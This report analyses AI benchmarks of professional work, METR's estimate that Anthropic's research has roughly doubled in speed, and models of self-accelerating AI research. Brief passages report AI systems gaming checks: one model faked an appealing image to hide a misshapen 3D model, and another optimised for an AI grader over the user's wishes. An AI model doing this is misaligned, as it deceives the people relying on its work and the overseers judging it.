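GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, gives a much more favourable picture. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI chose the test's 44 occupations by taking the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American economic output and, within each, the mainly knowledge-based occupations with the largest total pay. Each occupation has 30 tasks. The 44 are less than 5 percent of the occupations on the American list, but they account for a good deal of American office work.

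| | MIT survey | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 6,648 written tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Success means | a manager could use the answer unedited | experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| High score | above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks | 83% on a subset of tasks | 41.3% |
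| Models | best of late 2025 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

The 83 percent score is out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). That gain can't be added to the old score because GDPval v2 uses different tasks.

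The models' release dates explain little of the difference between the tests. GPT-5.5 came out after GPT-5.4 but scored only 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index in July. The gap arises partly because a project can require several things to be right at once. If a model has an 83 percent chance of getting each of five independent parts right, it gets all five right 39 percent of the time. But a project would need about fifteen such parts to bring the success rate down to 6 percent, so the type of work must matter as well. Models have been weak at tasks such as modelling a ring or animating an advertisement, which few accountants have to do.

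The instructions differ too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval's task descriptions are detailed, while freelance clients often leave out what they want. A person given vague instructions asks the client or guesses what they would like. Models can be bad at this even when they are brilliant at hard problems. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted.

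AI judges can overstate how much AI work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom whose actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to catch this, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

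GDPval's tasks are closer to the work of clerks, analysts and junior lawyers than the Remote Labor Index's are, so the low scores on the Index's freelance projects in early 2026 were not good evidence that office work was safe. The high GDPval scores did not show that office work was about to disappear either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

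Epoch AI's researchers then tried AI on their own work, where a model has to gather the context itself. They gave six models eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A later round included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, but they show how a model can do most of an assignment and still need a person to finish it.

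### Reliability, compounding and retries

An employer usually needs work to be right far more than half the time. METR's 80% time horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons because success rises only gradually as tasks get shorter. If *b* is again the steepness of METR's curve, then

**80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/b)**

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *b* is 1, and an eleventh when *b* is about 0.6, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5.

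In the MIT results, success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found that by late 2025 the best models succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, but reached 80 percent only on tasks of about five minutes or less. An employer therefore gains little reliability by giving AI only the shorter written tasks.

Dividing a long job into short steps can make a model less likely to complete it, because errors compound, as in LeCun's argument about long answers. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time and cannot correct mistakes, it completes the job only 35 percent of the time. Cutting the error rate per step from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the completion rate to about 90 percent.

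Some work can tolerate more mistakes. If a ten-hour task in the MIT survey were a chain of ten one-hour tasks, each with a 60 percent success rate, models would complete it less than 1 percent of the time, but they succeeded about half the time. Mertens and colleagues suggest that only some steps are critical, and that longer written tasks don't contain many more of them. A report may still be usable if one paragraph is clumsy, for example, while one wrong line can stop a program from running. The survey doesn't show how well models carry out long chains of actions, because the models only had to write an answer of up to 700 words.

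Checking and retrying can recover much of the reliability lost when errors compound. In the ten-step example, if a checker catches every error and the model retries each failed step once, again with a 90 percent chance of success, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole job succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the checker catches only half the errors, the job succeeds 57 percent of the time.

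Retrying helps only if the model doesn't make the same mistake again. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts. The model may have had a 91 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, in which case taking the majority answer from five attempts would be right about 99 percent of the time, at five times the cost. Or it may always answer the same 62.5 percent of questions correctly and always fail the others, in which case extra attempts are useless.

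In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, a second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it passed or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelance fee of about $600. At Fable 5.2's success rate, with the same spending, each success would cost about $360.

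Someone still has to check the AI's work. The average project takes a freelancer 29 hours. Suppose a person spends two hours checking the AI's version and then does the project from scratch if it isn't good enough. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, a hundred projects would take about 1,900 hours of human work instead of 2,900. A company with a fixed amount of such work could therefore cut its human hours by about a third, even though the AI fails at most projects.

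## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and its use of AI is probably the main reason. Both conclusions come from METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. METR saw far more internal data than outsiders usually do, but readers can check little of its reasoning. Individual researchers claim much larger gains from AI, but the company as a whole gains much less because AI speeds up only part of the work.

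### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

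The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the faster pace lasts, progress that would have taken the company two years at the earlier pace will take about one.

The confidence interval omits some sources of uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered the interviews and evidence that it could not publish. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, and 8 months at 3 times.

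The result depends on when the faster period began. Anthropic fitted a similar trend in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The higher figure is based on a two-month jump, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend. METR's estimate covers a full year and includes several later models.

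METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He also says that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result therefore doesn't just reflect what METR already believed, though the people who worked on the assessment still disagree about it.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck but has little confidence in this, because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

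### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, not 80 percent of the research itself. Suppose Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1 and its current rate is 1.9. If AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the rate without that contribution would be about 1.2. AI's contribution would therefore make progress about 1.6 times as fast. The full effect is probably a little larger, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

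The 80 percent figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR also believes that AI's contribution has grown and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If so, either those causes have since faded or Anthropic is now moving faster than its average for the year suggests.

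METR is more confident in ruling out one rival explanation, that Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster. Steady growth in compute can't explain why capability has started to grow faster, because if compute triples every year, it should add roughly the same number of points to the index each year. Even if all of Anthropic's progress came from training compute, compute would have to start growing about eightfold a year for capability to grow 1.9 times as fast. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

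If growth in training compute did not speed up, better methods must have contributed much more than before. Suppose compute and better methods each contributed half of the old growth. If total growth rises from 1 to 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.5, the contribution of better methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.4. Anthropic must therefore be improving its methods 2.8 times as fast as before.

More productive researchers may not be enough to achieve that, because researchers also need experimental compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt for how quickly methods improve:

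**speed of improvement ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45**

With experimental compute unchanged, improving methods 2.8 times as fast would take 6.5 times as much research labour. If experimental compute grew along with labour, 2.8 times as much of each would be enough.

Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to increase their experimental compute to match. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In the formula, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain when labour and compute grow by the same factor. Applying that to METR's 80 percent gives a rough estimate of 44 percent for AI's share. METR's finding about training compute does not show whether experimental compute grew, because a company can use more compute for experiments without using more to train its final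 models.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI causing the acceleration. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute only because AI could make good use of it, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction still matters for policy, because if the extra compute is necessary, a government could limit the speed-up by restricting it. Tadepalli sees this as a point in favour of such restrictions.

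### How far to trust the estimate

METR's report originally ran to about 100 pages. The evidence Anthropic removed from it includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz believes the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it all.

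METR's relationship with Anthropic is also a reason for some caution about the assessment. METR notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

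The index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check and therefore easy to train on. If progress on these tasks doubles in speed, progress in drafting difficult contracts or managing clients may speed up much less. METR's estimate is therefore better evidence about the pace of AI research than about how soon AI could replace office workers. But METR also saw signs that the index has sometimes understated how fast AI's real-world effects were growing.

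Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company now gains 28.5 points a year, that is 1.9 times a normal pace of 15 points, but only about 1.4 times a normal pace of 20. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Its two possible explanations for the lower figure are that the early scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

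METR's estimate also seems to conflict with Naam's reading of the public evidence, that growth has not sped up. Both can be right if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Suppose the best model improves by 15 points a year and Anthropic starts 10 points behind it. If Anthropic doubles its pace to 30 points a year, it needs eight months to catch up, and during that time the top score rises no faster than before. Among the models that Epoch AI rated, none of Anthropic's held the top score between September 2024 and June 2026, so catching up may well be part of what happened.

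Catching up is often easier than leading, because a company can copy methods that others have already found. If that explains much of Anthropic's progress, the company should slow down now that it is at the front. If AI is the main cause, the best results from public models should start improving faster as Anthropic releases the models it has been using internally. Results from late 2026 and 2027 should help distinguish between these explanations.

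### How Anthropic's own estimates compare

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

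METR thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research.

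Anthropic has also published estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. Both are consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9, because the Opus figure is a minimum and the Haiku figure is within METR's confidence interval and leaves out newer models.

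The August estimate is harder to compare with the others because it compares research with AI to research without AI, while the ratio of 1.9 compares Anthropic's present progress with its past progress. By the August measure, METR's figures imply a speed-up of roughly 1.6, or somewhat more if AI's help in the earlier period is included. So Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" may have been literally true but misleading. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, agreed with METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much (ETV Bharat).

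### Why personal gains are larger than research gains

Suppose AI helps a researcher with 40 percent of her work and makes that part four times as fast. A job that used to take ten hours now takes seven, made up of one hour for the part that AI speeds up and six for everything else. She works 1.4 times as fast overall, though she may sincerely report that AI makes her four times as fast. If *p* is the share of her work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, then

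**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

| Speed-up on the tasks AI helps with | AI helps with 40% of the work | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| instant | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |

As AI gets faster at the tasks it helps with, the share of work it can help with soon matters more than further gains in speed. If AI makes 40 percent of the work four times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.4 times faster. Making that 40 percent instant would raise the overall speed-up only to 1.7, while extending the fourfold speed-up to 90 percent of the work would raise it to 3.1.

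A company loses more of the gain from faster coding when it runs experiments. An experiment that needs a week on the company's computers still takes a week, however quickly someone wrote the code. Researchers can use the time they save to prepare more experiments, but those experiments compete for the same compute. Finally, better methods are only one source of better models, so total progress speeds up less than research on methods does.

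People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken her a day without it. If she would not have spent a day on the chart, it was worth less to her than a day's work, and the value of her output rose much less than her speed at making charts.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict reading of the claim in its title. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to keep its AI or to swap it for technical staff who worked four times as fast in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. According to the article, a gain of that size is very unlikely. By Greenblatt's formula, such a gain would make methods improve about 2.1 times as fast if experimental compute stayed the same. That is less than the 2.8 times in the earlier example, which is another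 reason to suspect that AI assistance was not the only cause of the acceleration.

### What trials and surveys add

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work, because chance decides who works with AI or on which tasks. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The tools they used are long out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to the current speedup, but it remains good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time.

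When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, according to METR's explanation quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made the time they recorded for any one task unreliable.

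METR thinks the trial probably understated how much AI helps, because some developers refused to work without it. Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and does nothing for the rest. If everyone who gains from AI refuses to give it up, the trial will include only those who gain nothing and will show no speedup.

One way round this is to compare models with each other, as METR did with Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in its randomised pilot of 30 November 2026. But this kind of trial can't measure the total effect of AI. If a developer works twice as fast with the older model as without AI, and 2.4 times as fast with the newer one, the trial would show a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

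Researchers can survey people about the total effect, but the answers depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked, and their speed by a factor of 3. One would expect speed to rise more than value if people use AI for extra, less valuable tasks. Respondents estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

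The answers were fairly consistent, but they could still be too high. Respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times for early 2025, when AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's trial. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, also gave lower estimates than other respondents.

The highest figures come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. In October, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain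 does not produce an equal gain for the company. If the answers were literally true of all research work, methods would improve 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, even with no extra compute for experiments.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) had already argued that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing may have influenced the answers.

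Counts of code don't depend on people's memories, but an AI may write 200 lines where a good engineer would write 50. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the extra code speeds up research. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. For example, if coding has a weight of 40 percent in a formula like Greenblatt's, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the estimate depends on how useful each line is. If half of the new code adds nothing, the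 same calculation gives about 1.7.

### How much research AI does by itself

AI companies also measure how much of the work AI can do without close direction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed, so any bias in the models' ratings would affect the 26 percent figure.

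This measure, which Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index, does not directly show how much faster research is going. If AI took over 26 percent of the work and needed no human time for it, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. Time spent supervising the AI reduces that gain, while AI's help with the other 74 percent increases it. The index can also rise quickly because Anthropic gives Claude more responsibility for work it could already do.

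OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI made this judgement itself, using its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on tasks of four to eight hours that the system completed successfully, people still had to step in more than half the time. Such a system can save researchers time, but they can't leave it unsupervised for hours.

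METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

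METR also found that models did badly at designing new evaluations, where there was no simple score to improve. But two papers are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

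## Whether AI-driven research can keep accelerating itself

A company that has doubled its pace of progress may stay at the new pace, slow down again or keep getting faster. Suppose AI tools raise its pace from 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to 30. If it stays at 30, the speed-up was a one-off. If its better models then raise the pace to 45 and later to 70, without new staff or chips, the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR's estimate that Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as before is consistent with either case.

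A one-off doubling in the speed of AI research would cut a ten-year wait for some capability to five years. A self-sustaining acceleration might cut it to two or three, with most of the progress in the last few months, so workers and governments would get much less warning.

### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham and colleagues build their model in steps, and the first step leaves AI out. Each year's improvement in algorithms depends on how many people work on them and how good the algorithms already are. Earlier discoveries can help with later ones, but researchers also tend to find the easy ones first.

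The balance between these two effects can be measured as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the yearly improvement when the existing level of efficiency rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same staff add twice as much each year as they did at the start, but the percentage growth rate is half what it was because the base is four times as large. Growth speeds up without more staff only if the elasticity is above 1, and in industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1. Those industries have kept growing steadily only by putting more and more effort into research.

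The second step adds AI. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps researchers find better algorithms. Growth can then accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, provided that

**return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

Research effort here combines people, experimental compute and the AI that works on research. The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in that effort. If the return is 1, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress so much harder that research effort must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. The other two terms determine whether better AI supplies the extra effort.

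Suppose the product is 0.5, and newly hired staff improve algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent. The better models then add another 0.5 percent, the models after those add 0.25 percent, and so on, up to a total of 2 percent, twice the effect of the new staff alone. If the product is 1.1, each round adds more than the one before, and the total has no limit. A feedback loop well below the threshold can therefore double a company's pace, so a doubling at Anthropic does not show that the company has crossed it.

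### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on two of the three terms. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, and research staff and experimental compute to triple as well, which makes the return to research 1. For the response of capability they use 6.5, the slope of the relation between index scores and the logarithm of training compute. At that slope, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. The remaining term, *x*, is the response of research effort to capability:

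**1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* must be above about 0.15**

For AI-driven research to keep accelerating itself, each extra index point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured *x* directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to rise by a factor of e^(0.15 × 16), or about eleven.

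Even 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold figure describes individual work, and the authors think it is very likely an overestimate. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in individual work raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5 percent per point.

The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in an October poll falls short of the rise required. The elevenfold requirement applies to a gain of 16 points, and the staff were describing a later and better model. Claude Opus 5, released in July, already scored about 20 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at 15 percent per point, that gain requires a twentyfold rise. The poll also asked about individual work, and by the same formula a twelvefold gain there raises research effort only 3.9-fold.

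However, an average since early 2025 can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect *x* to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The uplift in the October poll was twice the one reported for Claude Mythos 5. If, for illustration, the October model scored 4 points higher than Mythos 5, the doubling would come to 17 percent per point for individual work and about 10 percent per point for research effort. Polls are poor evidence, but with that gap, these would suggest that the loop has strengthened.

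The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.5 for small models to a factor of 10 for everything that goes into a modern one. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate, assuming research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
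|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the 9 percent figure is already above the threshold, though the 5 percent figure is still below it. The conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on an input that researchers widely disagree about.

The calibration also dates from 15 September, seven weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. If Anthropic's methods now improve much faster than they used to, the return to research may be higher than 1. But research inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. For the same improvement in methods, faster growth in inputs implies a lower return. Updating the calibration would therefore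 require figures for how fast methods are improving and how fast inputs are growing, which companies don't publish.

### What could hold the loop back

Even a loop that is strong enough at first can weaken if research runs short of something that better AI does not supply.

Experimental compute is the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace it. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the companies changed their mix of compute and labour as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. An elasticity above 1 would mean that a large supply of AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, while one below 1 would mean that compute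 limits research effort however many AI researchers a company runs. If it is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have set off the acceleration without AI.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, which used raw compute, was 2.58, well above 1. But frontier models were growing throughout the period, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. If a company's compute and model size both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

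The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second estimate depends on how the number of near-frontier experiments changed, but this assumption holds that number constant. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the threshold.

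People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that clever researchers need less compute, because they choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier model is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many. But that is a one-time gain. To keep accelerating on fixed compute, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

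Compute also matters because some discoveries pay off only at large scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that size, even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested.

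Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation in the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models are based on. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these changes account for more than ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that the researchers can explain.

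If that is right, a company with fixed compute would miss most of the benefit of such discoveries. It might also overlook them, because an idea that works only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test. The calibration's return to research would also be too high for a company that stopped adding compute, because it is based on years when training compute grew about fourfold annually.

However, this extrapolates far beyond the study's evidence. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

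Data could run short too. Filtering low-quality text out of the training set helps a great deal, but most of the gain comes only once. The exercises that companies use for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity, and AI can help write them, at least where a computer can check the answers.

AI also seems to exhaust its own good ideas quickly. METR let an AI agent spend increasing amounts of money on making a small language model train faster, a task on which human programmers compete in public. Each 1 percent improvement in the record speed costs people roughly $2,500. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but had almost stopped making progress by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and his METR colleague Manish Shetty compare such agents to apple pickers who quickly clear the branches they can reach. The result comes from a single run, and more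 capable agents may get further. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson responded to the argument from diminishing returns. They assumed that AI has taken over all AI research. In that case, halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number a company can run on the same chips. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency. If efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research, the AI workforce quadruples and the next doubling comes sooner. If efficiency doubles only 0.8 times, the workforce grows 1.7-fold and progress slows.

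Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, which makes diminishing returns a weaker objection than it first appears. But AI has not taken over all AI research, and a high past return does not show what would happen if experimental compute stopped growing.

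In practice, compute probably would not stop growing. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips for training and experiments. This can speed up progress even if software improvements alone could not sustain the acceleration. But companies have to wait for power stations and data centres to be built, and in the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

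### Why acceleration might come in spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training requires two consecutive processes that take five days each, and AI can speed up only the second. Making that process five times as fast cuts the whole job from ten days to six, but making it fifty times as fast only cuts the job to 5.1 days. Progress is rapid at first, then almost stops until somebody speeds up the first process.

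Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, so even an excellent optimiser soon exhausts the possible gains. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period in which progress temporarily meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They expect the biggest gains where a computer can easily check the result, as in making finished models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

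Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a measure that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

**reproduction number = research gain from better AI × share that reaches the next model ÷ rate at which research gets harder**

Suppose an improvement in AI could make research 20 percent more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next model. If the improvement also makes further progress 8 percent harder, the reproduction number is 10/8, or 1.25, and each improvement leads to a larger one. As a line of research nears exhaustion, the difficulty rises and the number falls below 1 again. A new kind of model could open another line of research and start another spurt.

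Rapid progress does not prove that the number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and compute speed up progress without changing the number. A company can also pass 1 without noticing, because every gain has to wait until the next model is ready. If the number is 1.5 and each new model takes six months, a small lead needs at least ten months to double, however much the company spends.

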